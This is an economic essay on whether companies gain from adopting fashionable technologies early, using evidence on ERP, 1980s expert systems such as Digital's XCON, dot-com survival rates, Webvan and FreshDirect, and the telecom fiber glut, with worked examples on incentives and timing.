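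Share-price gains from a blockchain name alone were shorter-lived. Jain and Jain (2019), in *Blockchain hysteria*, studied companies that added "blockchain" or "bitcoin" to their names and found that the abnormal gains lasted two months and had turned negative by the fifth. The best-known case is Long Island Iced Tea, a drinks company whose shares rose almost 300 percent in December 2017 when it renamed itself Long Blockchain.

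Companies are renaming themselves again, this time after AI, but investors have mostly reacted less strongly. Lamont counted 33 AI-themed name changes on major US exchanges between 2023 and April 2026. Most were by very small companies and, as far as he knew, did not produce spectacular jumps in share price. One exception was the shoe company Allbirds, whose shares rose 582 percent in a day when it announced that it was turning to AI and would become NewBird AI, though its market value rose only from $22 million to $148 million.

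In draft figures reported by CXO Advisory, blockchain announcements lifted the cheapest third of the shares by 39 percent and the most expensive third not at all. This suggests that a sudden jump in the share price is mainly an incentive for managers of small, low-priced companies. In the large companies that Wang studied, the reward was reputation and pay.

### What managers gain, and what others can learn from it

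Suppose a chief executive owns 1 percent of a company and spends $1 million of its money on a fashionable system that turns out to be worthless. The executive's shares lose about $10,000 in value. If Wang's average applies and adopting the system causes the raise, the executive's pay would rise by $45,000 the next year. The executive would lose money overall only if he or she owned more than 4.5 percent of the company, which few heads of large companies do.

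This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A board that can't judge a technology may reasonably take its adoption as a sign of an alert manager, and the manager may believe in the technology too. *Popular Concepts beyond Organizations* (Wang, 2009) describes an "airline magazine syndrome", in which a chief executive reads about an innovation on a flight and then demands that the company act on it. Managers can also overspend because they fear being blamed for a visible failure.

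The press coverage that prompts such decisions doesn't measure merit either. Wang's 2009 study counted articles about ERP and found that coverage rose with the prominence of business problems ERP was supposed to solve, but not with the prominence of the problem its makers originally designed it to solve. The pitch for ERP had shifted to whatever was worrying companies at the time.

All this reduces what an outsider can infer from a list of adopters. In the earlier example of Jensen's model, two favorable reports raised a firm's estimate that a technology is profitable from 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose the reports are simply other firms' adoptions, and that managers earn praise and pay for adopting. They still adopt a good technology with probability 0.8, but they now adopt a bad one with probability 0.7 instead of 0.4. Two adoptions then raise the estimate only to

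$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.7^2} \approx 0.57.$$

The firm would have to see nine adoptions and no refusals before its estimate passed 0.75. Even that assumes the nine firms decided independently. Economists have also modeled "informational cascades", in which firms discount their own judgement and copy earlier firms. In a cascade, the ninth adoption adds no new information.

Other companies' early spending is therefore weak evidence that spending early was wise. Their results are better evidence, and those results were fairly good for most of the technologies in Wang's study.

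### The case for taking fashion seriously

Wang drew a more favorable conclusion from the same data. Most of the eight technologies became part of the adopting companies' ordinary work after the excitement faded, and adopters performed better after a year or two of disruption. Wang contrasts this with management techniques such as quality circles and total quality management, which brought few lasting benefits and which many companies abandoned once the fashion passed. On this reading, fashion is a useful but imperfect guide to which technologies are worth having, and a company might sensibly accept a poor year in exchange for a better reputation and a later gain.

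However, the eight technologies are a favorable sample because all had become popular enough for large companies to report budgets for them. The sample leaves out technologies that attracted headlines but few buyers.

Better evidence comes from ERP, because researchers could separate the purchase of a system from its use. *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (Hitt, Wu and Xiaoge, 2002) had already found that companies investing in ERP tended to perform better, but this might only mean that successful companies buy more software. *Which Came First, IT or Productivity?* (Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu, 2007) used one large vendor's records of all its US customers from 1998 to 2005, covering 698 public companies. The records showed when each customer bought a system and when it began using it, often years later.

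Aral and colleagues found that buying ERP software was unrelated to a company's performance, while starting to use it was associated with better performance. They concluded that using ERP causes the gains, because if prosperous companies simply bought more software, performance should already have been high at the time of purchase.

That design is stronger than comparing buyers with non-buyers, but cause and effect could still be reversed. A company that runs into trouble after signing the contract may cancel the project before going live, so good health could be a cause of successful installation rather than a result of it.

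The same records show a selection effect in later purchases. Companies could add software for managing suppliers or customers only after installing ERP, and good performance was associated with buying these additions as well as with using them. Aral and colleagues suggest that companies that gained from ERP went on to buy more, while those that failed with it stopped. Buyers of the additions had therefore already succeeded with ERP, so their results would be too optimistic a guide for a company starting without it.

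Gains may take so long to appear because an ERP system can take years to install. Scientific-Atlanta, a maker of electronics and telecommunications equipment, decided on ERP in 1992, bought it in December 1994 and had it fully running in January 1997. A company in the middle of such a project pays for a system it can't yet use, which fits the poor first year and better third year in Wang's data.

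Gains also followed large one-off investments in software that companies built or commissioned for themselves. Bessen and Righi (2019), in *Shocking Technology*, used online résumés to find years in which a company sharply increased the share of software developers among its staff. These years made up 12 percent of their observations but contained 47 percent of the total increase in developers' jobs. After these bursts, productivity rose by about 5 percent, revenue by 11 percent and employment by 7 percent on average, relative to other companies over the same period.

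An average of this kind can hide many bad outcomes. Bessen and Righi cite a McKinsey study of 5,400 technology projects costing over $15 million each, in which 17 percent went badly enough to threaten the company's existence. They also give examples of what led to the bursts of hiring, such as Danske Bank's need to adapt its computer systems to a group of Baltic banks it had acquired. The bank was spending for a reason specific to the company, so the gains from such projects offer little support for buying what everyone else is buying.

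The evidence on ERP supports buying a fashionable system, but not necessarily buying it early. Aral and colleagues compared companies before and after they began using ERP, and Wang compared heavier investors with lighter ones. Neither study compared companies that bought during the excitement with similar ones that bought the same system three years later, when suppliers and consultants had more experience installing it.

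## Expert systems: what follow-up surveys found

*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) traced individual commercial systems built in the early and mid-1980s and found that companies had stopped using most of them by 1992. The research on ERP could not show how long each system lasted, because it followed companies rather than systems. The people who worked on XCON, Digital Equipment's expert system for configuring customers' orders, left detailed accounts of what it took to keep such a system going.

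### How XCON worked and why upkeep grew

Digital sold its VAX computers with so many options that most orders were one of a kind. Some left out a necessary part, and others combined parts that would not work together. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which caused a bottleneck. According to *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), three attempts to automate the job with conventional programming had failed before Digital turned to researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in 1978.

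In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes the program he wrote there. A rule memory held statements of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". A working memory held descriptions of the parts ordered and the configuration so far. An interpreter compared every rule with the working memory, chose one whose conditions all held, and carried out its action. That changed the working memory, so different rules now applied, and the cycle repeated. A typical order took about 1,000 steps. One rule, roughly, was that if the next module to place is a terminal interface with no panel space yet, and a suitable rack has enough free slots, then check the panel space. When two rules applied and one was a special case of the other, the interpreter chose the more specific one.

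This design was attractive because a programmer could add a rule without rewriting the rest of the program. McDermott's first version had 250 rules and took three person-months to build. He then showed its output to Digital's experts and wrote new rules whenever they found a mistake. Five months later the program had 750 rules, and he was surprised that special situations needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. In a formal test, six experts checked 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital began using the program regularly in January 1980.

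New special situations kept arising because Digital kept changing its products. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. The program still performed satisfactorily, but its maintainers found it increasingly hard to change. A new rule can take effect in situations that an older rule used to handle, so a correction sometimes meant redesigning a whole group of rules. Digital eventually developed a new programming language, RIME, to make XCON's successor easier to maintain.

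Digital also had trouble finding people to maintain XCON. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside the company, describes a maintenance group made up mostly of engineers with no AI expertise, working in a language none of them knew. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. Digital later trained its maintainers with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

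XCON was probably still a good investment. *Putting Knowledge to Work*, a late-1980s report in *Time*, puts its savings at $25 million a year. Bobrow and colleagues put the development effort at more than 50 person-years. If each person-year cost Digital $100,000, which is only an assumption, the total was about $5 million, or a fifth of one year's reported savings. The savings figure is unaudited, but the project would have paid for itself even if that figure were several times too high.

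Digital nearly cancelled XCON three times. Bobrow and colleagues blame the term "expert system", which led people to expect expert performance immediately, while the prototype kept making mistakes. If the managers had cancelled it, they would have saved the money still to be spent on it, and nobody could have shown them what they had lost.

### What forecasters expected

XCON's success helped to persuade investors that AI was about to become a large industry. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, reprints a 1985 projection of the industry's revenue, given here in millions of dollars:

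| | 1985 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers built for AI | 364 | 1,570 |
| Visual recognition | 168 | 840 |
| Expert systems | 74 | 810 |
| Natural language | 59 | 650 |
| Voice recognition | 33 | 270 |
| AI programming languages | 21 | 105 |
| **Total, without government contracts** | **719** | **4,245** |

Gill reports that a market predicted to reach $4 billion turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller. Expert systems made up only about a fifth of that 1985 projection, and the largest item was specialized computers.

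Sales of software for building expert systems also fell short. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now* (1990), a trade newsletter's annual review, estimated that US vendors earned about $30 million from mid-priced tools and $22 million from mainframe tools in 1989. The 1985 projection for expert systems in 1989 was $570 million. The newsletter's editors admitted that their method was "less than scientific", and the projection may have included consulting and sales abroad.

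Such differences in coverage can be very large. Butler Cox's *Expert Systems in Business* (1987), a London consultancy's report to its corporate members, cites estimates of US spending on expert systems in 1986 that ranged from $400 million to $1 billion. The 1985 projection had put 1986 revenue at $145 million. Market researchers evidently disagreed about how big the market already was, which was a good reason in 1987 to distrust their forecasts for 1992.

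In December 1986 *New Scientist* ran an article on expert systems headlined "the bubble bursts", and a few months later the head of Alvey, the British government's research program, cut his forecast for 1990. Butler Cox mentioned both warnings but still told its members in October 1987 that the time to act had come. Four years earlier it had advised them to stick to small experiments, mainly for their educational value.

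The industry's finances got worse almost immediately. In *Expert systems* (1988), Johnson, Hewett and colleagues at the research firm Ovum called 1987–88 a "terrible period" in which the four leading US software start-ups all lost money and cut staff. But Cutter Information Corp. found that companies using expert systems grew steadily more confident over the same years, and Johnson and colleagues saw working applications multiply, particularly in banks.

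### Gill's survey

Gill took a catalogue of commercial expert systems compiled in 1987, tracked down an important subset of them by telephone and collected detailed information on each. In the five years after 1987, companies abandoned or stopped using most of these systems, while about a third continued to thrive.

This method is useful because the list existed before anyone knew which systems would last. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* used the more common method of searching publications and found records of 440 systems in use. People write articles about a system when it is new and working but seldom publish another when they switch it off, so this kind of count rises as systems are introduced and does not fall as they are abandoned.

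According to Gill's analysis, the most important reasons many systems were short-lived appeared to be managerial. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep the people who had built it, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organization's priorities changed. Failure to meet technical or economic objectives was not the cause.

Other evidence from the time makes these reasons plausible. The market research firm INPUT (1989) found that in 95 percent of its sample, no end users built or modified expert systems. Programmers did the work, and usually the same person wrote the knowledge base, programmed the links to other software and solved the technical problems. If that person left, the company might have nobody who understood the system. Digital's difficult handover took a year even with the original researchers helping, and few companies had a university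 laboratory to help them.

Still, "managerial" reasons can have economic causes. A company that does not replace a departed developer may have decided that the system is not worth another salary, and changed priorities may mean that managers found a better use for the money. The people Gill telephoned may also have preferred to blame management or users rather than a program they had built or bought. Gill's finding is good evidence that the programs could do their jobs, but weaker evidence that better management would have kept them in use.

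The one-third share could be too high or too low. Gill would have had trouble finding anyone to ask about a system if the company had closed or nobody remembered it, which would inflate the share of survivors. But Johnson and colleagues found that, as late as mid-1987, banking systems described as operational had often turned out to be trials. If the 1987 catalogue included some of those, part of the apparent decline is trials ending normally.

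Gill's figure of one third is also hard to judge, because there is no comparable figure for conventional programs of the same age. A short life doesn't necessarily mean a loss, either. A system that costs $50,000 and saves $40,000 a year pays for itself in fifteen months, and a company that drops it after three years is $70,000 ahead. It is not known how many of the abandoned systems paid for themselves.

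### Large commitments and small ones

If a company's system ended up among the other two-thirds, its loss depended heavily on the size of its initial commitment. *Low End expert systems in business* gives costs ranging from the low five figures to several million dollars, with small systems making up the majority.

Companies that took the expensive route often started with a Lisp machine, a workstation designed to run the programming language that AI researchers preferred. Symbolics, the largest company in AI, made its money from these machines. Buyers then discovered that general-purpose workstations and personal computers could do the work. In 1987, sales of software tools costing $3,000 to $10,000 overtook sales of those costing $30,000 to $100,000, according to Johnson and colleagues, who also described a dramatic reversal in Symbolics' fortunes. If a project failed, a company could give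 an ordinary computer to someone else, but a specialized machine was more of a sunk cost. Specialized machines had been the largest item in the 1985 projection.

Governments also made large commitments. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a national program to build a new kind of computer using AI techniques. Butler Cox saw the announcement as the real impetus for heavy investment elsewhere, including Britain's Alvey program, European Community research and a joint venture of eleven US computer suppliers. In Europe alone, governments and industry spent several billion dollars over the next six years. These programs were a response to Japan's plans, since its project had barely started and had no results yet. In *Expert systems in UK business*, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins recalled how the announcement made AI scientists, who had been working in a "remote backwater", suddenly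 famous and well funded. Scientists and journalists did not always separate what was already possible from what researchers hoped to do eventually, and businesses confused the two.

D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found much more modest results in British companies. They approached fifteen organizations, ten users and five service companies, and visited all but one. They chose those most likely to have interesting experience, so the sample represents the leaders. Even there, the most experienced teams had only eight to twelve working applications, and some famous companies had none. The next most experienced group had two to five applications each, mostly built by tiny teams that began with modest goals. A typical system took between three person-months and two person-years to build. Starting with a large project seemed riskier, mainly because of how people reacted to it rather than faults in the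 program, though d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins called this finding unconfirmed.

DuPont, the US chemicals company, took the modest approach furthest. *Small tailored expert systems for private companies* (Rounds) describes DuPont's program, drawing on a 1987 interview with Ed Mahler, who ran it. Starting in October 1985, DuPont gave employees a two-day course in using shells and let them write small systems for their own work on computers they already had. By April 1987, about 800 people had taken the course and had written hundreds of simple applications. Time reported 200 systems in use and a target of 2,000 by 1990.

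Mahler put the annual return at around 700 percent, but he counted only training as the investment. Suppose a course costs $1,000 and the resulting system saves $8,000 a year, a return of 700 percent. If the employee also spent $3,000 worth of working time writing the system, the return falls to 100 percent. That would still be excellent, but this calculation leaves out employees who took the course and never wrote anything useful.

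DuPont was also unusual. Based on its survey, INPUT called end-user development of expert systems a "fiction" in most companies. Ingersoll Rand, a machinery maker, ran a program similar to DuPont's but gave more training to fewer people. It briefed about 450 managers for two hours each, then trained about 65 employees for four days. Two systems were complete by early 1987, with about a dozen more on the way.

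No follow-up seems to exist for either company. Gill's survey can't show whether small systems lasted longer than big ones, because it drew on a catalogue of commercial applications, which is unlikely to have listed an engineer's private tool for choosing a seal or a solvent. Small systems may well have fallen out of use sooner, since each depended on one person. The argument for DuPont's approach is that losing any one of them cost little.

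### What waiting cost

Companies that waited got a cheaper product. Butler Cox reported that in 1983 the software for building expert systems cost tens of thousands of dollars and needed specialized hardware that cost about as much. By 1987 some shells cost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars and ran on an ordinary personal computer.

Waiting also let companies learn from others' problems. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) describe PROSE, which AT&T used to configure telephone equipment. They identified maintenance as the most serious drawback of Digital's XCON and designed PROSE to be easier to maintain. PROSE kept its product knowledge in one place, as descriptions instead of rules scattered through a program, and flagged many contradictions automatically. Some of AT&T's products changed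 almost as fast as Digital's. Manual specifications for the first product had taken seven to fourteen days to reach the factory, and PROSE could deliver them on demand. But AT&T had also prepared while it waited, since the language behind PROSE came out of years of research at its own laboratories.

IBM also started late. It put an executive in charge of AI projects only in 1984, four years after Digital began relying on XCON, and had 50 systems running within about three years.

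These followers could learn from Digital because its staff published their difficulties, which most companies did not do. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins noticed that companies said less about a project the closer it came to giving them a competitive advantage, and that the people they visited talked most freely about their simplest systems. A company that waited for news would have heard a lot about small successes but little about the systems that mattered commercially.

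Some early users of expert systems got results. When Johnson and colleagues contacted 29 leading-edge banks in 1988, 19 had working systems. Security Pacific, a Californian bank, built a fraud detector within six months of its users requesting one, and reported that it prevented $144,000 of potential losses in a single weekend. Johnson and colleagues attributed this speed to experience that competitors lacked, but they did not measure the competitors. The weekend figure, from shortly after launch, is probably the bank's best result.

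No study shows what the typical company lost by waiting. Sviokla (1989), in *A Field-Based Investigation into the Effect of Expert System Use*, noted that little research had evaluated how commercial systems affected the performance of the organizations using them. Gill's survey followed systems, so it could not include companies that never built one. A useful comparison would match companies that began in 1985 with similar ones that began in 1990 or not at all. A 1987 questionnaire could have been the starting point for one. Of the 104 Butler Cox members who answered it, 13 percent had expert systems in operation, 62 percent had pilots or systems in development, 15 percent were considering them and 10 percent had done nothing. Nobody appears to have surveyed these members again to find out how they fared.

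The loss from waiting must have depended heavily on the problem. If XCON really saved Digital $25 million a year, each year's delay would have cost the company close to that, and Digital could not have relied on a rival to solve its configuration problem. Most companies had no such bottleneck. By waiting, they likely lost a few years' use of a system that, on Gill's figures, they would probably have stopped using anyway.

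### Whether the skills lasted

Early users could also hope to gain skills that would be useful when better AI came along. Rounds expected DuPont's and Ingersoll Rand's trained employees to be ready to use more powerful systems right away.

Some of the expertise found later uses, mostly in ordinary software. Gaines describes how the company behind the expert system shell Nexpert adapted its tools for "business rules", which let managers change a company's procedures without reprogramming its databases. Intellicorp, one of the four leading start-ups, moved into object-oriented programming, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*, the recollections of someone who worked on the vendors' financing. At a fermentation plant of the drug company Eli Lilly, an expert system saved one specialist 40 hours a month by taking over part of his monitoring work. He and many experienced colleagues retired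 in 1993, and the plant's engineers were still writing about the system's success in 2000.

The link to later AI is weaker. Modern systems learn from large amounts of data, whereas the central skill of the 1980s was interviewing experts and turning their answers into rules. Gaines observed in 2000 that translation, speech recognition and champion-level chess had all been achieved by other methods. Companies were also bad at retaining what they had learned. Gill listed the loss of developers as one of the main reasons systems fell out of use, and the developers' skills would have left with them.

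No study seems to have traced whether companies with AI groups in the 1980s did better with machine learning decades later. The lessons most likely to carry over were organizational, such as the need to train the people who will maintain a system. A company could have learned that lesson without building an expert system, since Polit had published it in a magazine by 1985.

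## Dot-com: survival counts and spending ahead of demand

By the best count, about half of dot-com companies failed. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, in strategy+business, reports that people asked informally for the failure rate usually guessed around 90 percent. Like Gill's survey of expert systems, the count started from a list made before the outcomes were known. It covers companies founded to do business on the internet, not established companies that began using the internet in their own work.

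### Counting the survivors

Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era*, studied start-ups that sent business plans to a single venture capital fund between 1998 and 2002. The plans are in the Business Plan Archive, which Kirsch began in 2002, and include some from companies that never raised money.

Of 1,142 applicants, 1,003 planned to make money through the internet. The researchers dropped 205 of these because they never had a website with something to sell, and another ten because their records were incomplete. A firm counted as a survivor if, in 2004, it or a company that had bought it still offered the service described in its plan. By this test, 376 of the remaining 788 firms (48 percent) survived.

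Some of these firms were eight years old by 2004 and others only three, so Goldfarb and colleagues also worked out survival by age. They took the share of firms that closed in their first year, then the share of the remainder that closed in the second, and so on. The chance of lasting five years is the product of the five yearly survival rates:

$$0.971 \times 0.877 \times 0.877 \times 0.846 \times 0.837 \approx 0.53$$

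Between 2000 and 2004, an average of 14 percent of the firms closed each year, with a low of 6 percent in 2000 and a high of 19 percent in 2004. Goldfarb and colleagues compared this with other industries in their early decades:

| Industry | Period | Average share of firms leaving each year |
|---|---|---|
| Dot-coms | 2000–2004 | 14% |
| Cars | 1900–1909 | 15% |
| Cars | 1910–1919 | 18% |
| Tires | 1905–1920 | 10% |
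| Tires | 1922–1931 | 19% |
| Television sets | 1950–1952 | 15% |
| Penicillin | 1943–1954 | 5.6% |

Dot-coms closed at about the same rate as early carmakers. Tire makers had a far worse year in 1921, when 30 percent of them left the industry.

Survival rates depend on which firms count as having entered the market. Jovanovic (2004), in *The Pre-Producers*, cites evidence that some 90 percent of the hundreds of would-be carmakers of the late 19th century never sold a car. If the 205 dot-coms that never opened for business count as failures, the dot-com survival rate falls to 38 percent, but the same change would lower the carmakers' rate much more. The dot-com survivors also include 57 firms that other companies had bought. If all 57 were failing when they were bought, the survival rate is about 40 percent. Neither adjustment brings the dot-com failure rate near 90 percent.

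A separate count supports the result. According to strategy+business, 55 percent of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for trade between companies were still active at least two years after the Nasdaq's low point in 2002.

### The belief in "Get Big Fast"

Goldfarb and colleagues blame the investors' losses on a strategy known as "Get Big Fast". A company following it spent heavily and accepted losses to win customers before its rivals could, because it expected the first large company in each market to keep that market. This makes sense where a service becomes more valuable as more people join. On the auction site eBay, for example, more sellers attract more buyers, who attract more sellers. An online toy shop gains much less from having many customers, because one customer does not care how many others there are.

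Investors had little evidence against spending ahead of demand until early 2000. After the 1998 Christmas season, journalists judged online shops by their sales and customer numbers, which beat expectations. Sales doubled or tripled the next Christmas, but few internet firms made a profit, and investors could no longer blame the losses on start-up problems.

Until then, venture capitalists could see what their competitors were investing in but not how those investments turned out. Goldfarb and colleagues model the result as an informational cascade among investors, and add a conflict of interest between fund managers and the people whose money they invest. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into a company that has a one-in-five chance of being worth $40 million and will otherwise be worth nothing. The stake is worth $8 million on average, so the fund's investors should expect a loss. But if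 the managers keep a fifth of any profit and bear none of the losses, they can expect to earn $1.2 million.

If Get Big Fast worked, the firms with the most money should have survived most often. Survival by funding looked like this:

| Private funding received | Firms | Still operating in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 478 | 47% |
| $8,200 to $1.1 million | 110 | 41% |
| $1.2 million to $9.2 million | 121 | 43% |
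| $9.4 million to $25 million | 39 | 49% |
| $25.2 million to $263.7 million | 40 | 67% |

Few firms founded after 2000 received large sums, so the high figure in the bottom row may partly reflect when those firms started. After adjusting for founding date and type of business, Goldfarb and colleagues found no statistically significant link between funding and survival. They still estimated that the best-funded firms closed about a third less often than firms with no funding, but 40 firms are too few to rule out chance. The data therefore do not rule out a survival benefit from heavy funding, but they make it unlikely that it helped most firms, especially since investors presumably picked better companies to begin with, which would have made funding look more useful than it was.

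### Whether too few companies started

The paper's title refers to a more surprising argument, that so many dot-coms survived because belief in Get Big Fast left them with fewer competitors. If founders believe that the first well-funded company will take the whole market, they have a reason to stay out once they see one there. Investors also backed single large companies with money that could have funded several small ones, and the large companies' hiring may have made staff too expensive for the rest. The crash then cut off funding for small ventures along with large ones. New commitments to internet venture funds fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001.

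Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that the high survival rate is their only empirical evidence that too few companies started. A simpler explanation for the rate is that a website with few customers costs much less to keep running than a tire factory with few customers. The number of internet firms receiving venture capital also rose from about 50 a quarter in mid-1998 to 490 in the first quarter of 2000, which does not look like a shortage. To support their argument, the researchers would need to find people who gave up on an idea because a big rival was already there, and such people leave few records.

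Goldfarb and colleagues' narrower claim, that investors put too much money into too few companies, has better support. They would have preferred smaller investments in more companies, and their claim doesn't imply that investors should have put more money into the internet overall.

### What investors got back

A firm that raised $20 million and now provides a modest living for ten people counts as a survivor, even though its investors did very badly. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 138 firms that had each raised at least $3 million, $2.92 billion in all. By 2004, 69 had closed, 17 had produced a payout for investors, averaging $72.6 million, and 52 were still private. Investors in the 86 firms with known outcomes lost 44.5 percent a year.

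The 52 private companies could have changed that figure. If each was worth as much as the average payout, the return on all 138 would have been 11.1 percent a year, which Goldfarb and colleagues considered optimistic. For the return to reach the 27 percent they treat as typical for venture capital, one company in the group would have had to return $10 billion, which only a company like Amazon, eBay or Yahoo! could have done.

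Investors who moved before the boom did much better. Goldfarb and colleagues cite a study by Robert Hendershott, who found that each dollar of venture capital invested in dot-coms from 1995 to 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001. Almost all the gain came from a handful of companies that investors backed between 1995 and 1997. Hendershott attributed this to those investors spotting the best opportunities early, rather than to any first-mover advantage their companies had.

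Amazon was among the winners, but for years this was hard to tell. Bezos (2001) wrote in *Jeff Bezos' 2000 letter to shareholders* that the company's shares had fallen more than 80 percent in a year, while its sales had grown from $1.64 billion to $2.76 billion. According to strategy+business, Amazon had its first profitable full year in 2003, and after 2005 its total losses since its founding still exceeded its total profits by $2 billion. Get Big Fast worked for Amazon, but starting early wasn't the only way to succeed in online retail. Newegg, which sells computers and electronics, launched in 2001 and had sales of $1.3 billion by 2005.

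### Webvan and FreshDirect

Two online grocers with similar plans expanded at very different speeds. Webvan began delivering to paying customers around San Francisco in June 1999. Five weeks later, according to CNNfn's *Webvan in $1B expansion* (1999), it placed a $1 billion order with the construction company Bechtel for automated warehouses in 26 markets, to be built within two years. Bechtel (1999) said each would handle as much as about 20 supermarkets. Only the first, in Oakland, was running. In the first half of that year, Webvan had taken in $395,000 and lost $35.1 million.

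Webvan completed three of the large warehouses, which ran at 30 to 40 percent of capacity, too little to break even. Wal-Mart, as strategy+business points out, built up demand first. It opened its first distribution center in 1970, when it already had 18 stores to supply.

In 2000 Webvan also bought a rival, HomeGrocer, for $1.1 billion in shares. The Seattle Times' *Webvan* (2001) reported that Webvan chose its own technology for the merged company, and that the shares it had paid with were worth less than $17 million by May 2001. Webvan closed in July 2001.

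Accounts differ on how much money Webvan used. GlobeSt's *Webvan Group Drives Off Into Sunset* (2001) says it raised about $800 million, while the encyclopedia entry *Webvan Group, Inc* says it spent roughly $1.2 billion. Webvan lost $144.6 million in 1999 and $453.3 million in 2000. *FreshDirect* (Dignan, 2004) puts its total deficit at $830 million.

FreshDirect served only New York City. It began building a plant there in late 1999 and took three years to launch, according to the encyclopedia entry *FreshDirect, LLC*. Supermarket News reported that the plant cost about $45 million of the $100 million the company had raised. FreshDirect bought standard software, whereas Webvan had written its own, and it bought Webvan's used crates for eight cents on the dollar. Its mistakes included spending a year and a few million dollars on a website that it then abandoned, a loss that a company with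 one plant could afford.

FreshDirect also built ahead of demand. In February 2004 its plant was running at 12 percent of capacity, lower than Webvan's. The cost per site was similar, since Webvan's $1 billion over 26 markets is about $38 million each. The main difference is that Webvan committed to 26 sites before learning whether one would work. FreshDirect's founder, Joe Fedele, said the company would not seriously consider expanding until the plant reached 70 percent of capacity. This is a trigger, an observable event fixed in advance that sets off the next stage.

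An invented example shows how confident a company would have to be to do what Webvan did. Suppose each site costs $40 million and will be worth $150 million if the business model works and nothing if it doesn't. The model works either everywhere or nowhere, with probability $p$. The company can build all 26 sites now, or build one, learn the answer in two years, and then build the other 25. With a 10 percent discount rate, the two plans are equally good for each of the 25 later sites when

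$$150p - 40 = \frac{p\,(150 - 40)}{1.21}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx 0.68.$$

A company should build everything at once if it is more than about two-thirds sure that its business model will work. If the chance of success is 30% ($p = 0.3$), building everything is worth $130 million, while building one site first is worth about $687 million. Building one site first would remain the better plan unless the delay cut the value of a successful site from $150 million to about $60 million or less. The Get Big Fast strategy therefore made sense only for a company that was very confident in its business model or believed latecomers would get almost nothing.

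Webvan had little reason for either, since it had five weeks of paid deliveries behind it and its customers could easily go back to the supermarket. Judged by what it could have known in July 1999, its spending was over-preparation, not just bad luck. In 2000, when Webvan could still have slowed down, strategy+business published an article on the flaws of home-delivery schemes.

FreshDirect's advantage may have come partly from operating in New York, where its trucks did not have to travel far. A consultant quoted by Dignan doubted that the approach would work as well in sprawling cities such as Dallas. Two companies are also too few to show how cautious grocers did on average.

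Patience saved FreshDirect from Webvan's losses, but it did not produce a good return. Fedele said the company became profitable in January 2004, but strategy+business, citing *Forbes*, dates its first profits to around 2006. Fortune (2016) reported that it had raised another $189 million to expand. It later moved to a larger automated depot in the Bronx and struggled to make money, according to Food Trade News' *ADUSA Will Sell FreshDirect To Ultrafast Delivery Service Getir* (2023). In late 2020, the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize and an investment firm agreed to buy it for a reported $408 million. If the investors put in only the $100 million and the $189 million, and received the whole price, they earned about 3.5 percent a year.

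### Established companies

*What Goes Up Must Come Down* (2018) recounts that many people in the 1990s believed smaller, more entrepreneurial firms were about to outflank large ones. An established company that shared this belief had a reason to move online quickly.

The best evidence on what such companies did comes from Kristina McElheran's 2015 study of US manufacturers, which used census data from the late 1990s. She found that market leaders were more likely than other firms to start buying from suppliers online, but commonly less likely to start selling online. A manufacturer can change how it orders parts largely by itself. Selling online is harder because customers have to change their habits too, and a leader has more existing sales to lose if they object. Labelling a whole company as early or late would miss this difference. The study does not show whether the leaders that held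 back on selling online lost anything by it.

Individual cases include failures both by companies that moved early and by companies that waited. In November 1999 the head of the online toy shop eToys dismissed competition from Toys "R" Us and Wal-Mart on the grounds that "We have first mover advantage". eToys went bankrupt in 2001, and both established retailers outlived it. Waiting and then buying a successful pioneer did not work for Ahold Delhaize, which paid about $327 million for its share of FreshDirect. Wahba (2023) reports that it was selling the business less than three years later.

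### The fiber glut

Telecommunications companies built ahead of demand on a much larger scale than the grocers. In the late 1990s, firms including Global Crossing, Williams Communications and Level 3 laid optical fiber to carry internet traffic over long distances. Many in the industry believed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, a claim associated with the carrier WorldCom. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second, so a network built for the faster rate would be almost entirely unused at the slower one.

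The research firm TeleGeography estimated in 2002 that companies were using less than 3 percent of the fiber they had installed. That figure overstates the mistake, because extra strands cost little compared with digging the trench, and even a careful company buries far more fiber than it needs. Clearer evidence of overbuilding is that several companies had dug along the same routes and could not earn enough to pay their debts. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion. Williams Communications followed in April, and WorldCom, which had also committed a huge accounting fraud, filed in July. A Singaporean company then bought 61.5 percent of Global Crossing for $250 million, a price that valued a network that had cost billions at about $400 million.

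The cables stayed in the ground, and other organizations used them. A group of US universities took over unused strands for a research network, and from the mid-2000s Google bought fiber to link its data centers. Cheap capacity also helped services such as online video, which move large amounts of data per customer.

The investors' loss therefore differed from the public's. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a network that nobody will need for ten years, goes bankrupt and sells it for $10 million. Its investors lose $90 million, but some of that passes to the buyer, who gets the network for a tenth of its cost, and to the buyer's customers. Society as a whole loses the cost of building too soon. At a 10 percent discount rate, building the network in ten years would have cost $39 million in today's money, so the early start wasted $61 million. If low prices attract enough new users to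 fill the network after three years, the waste falls to about $25 million, and the benefits of cheap capacity in the meantime could outweigh it.

The investment may still have been a bad one for the people who paid for it. A company can count only the gains it expects to keep, but a government deciding whether to build ahead of demand can also count the gains to everyone else.

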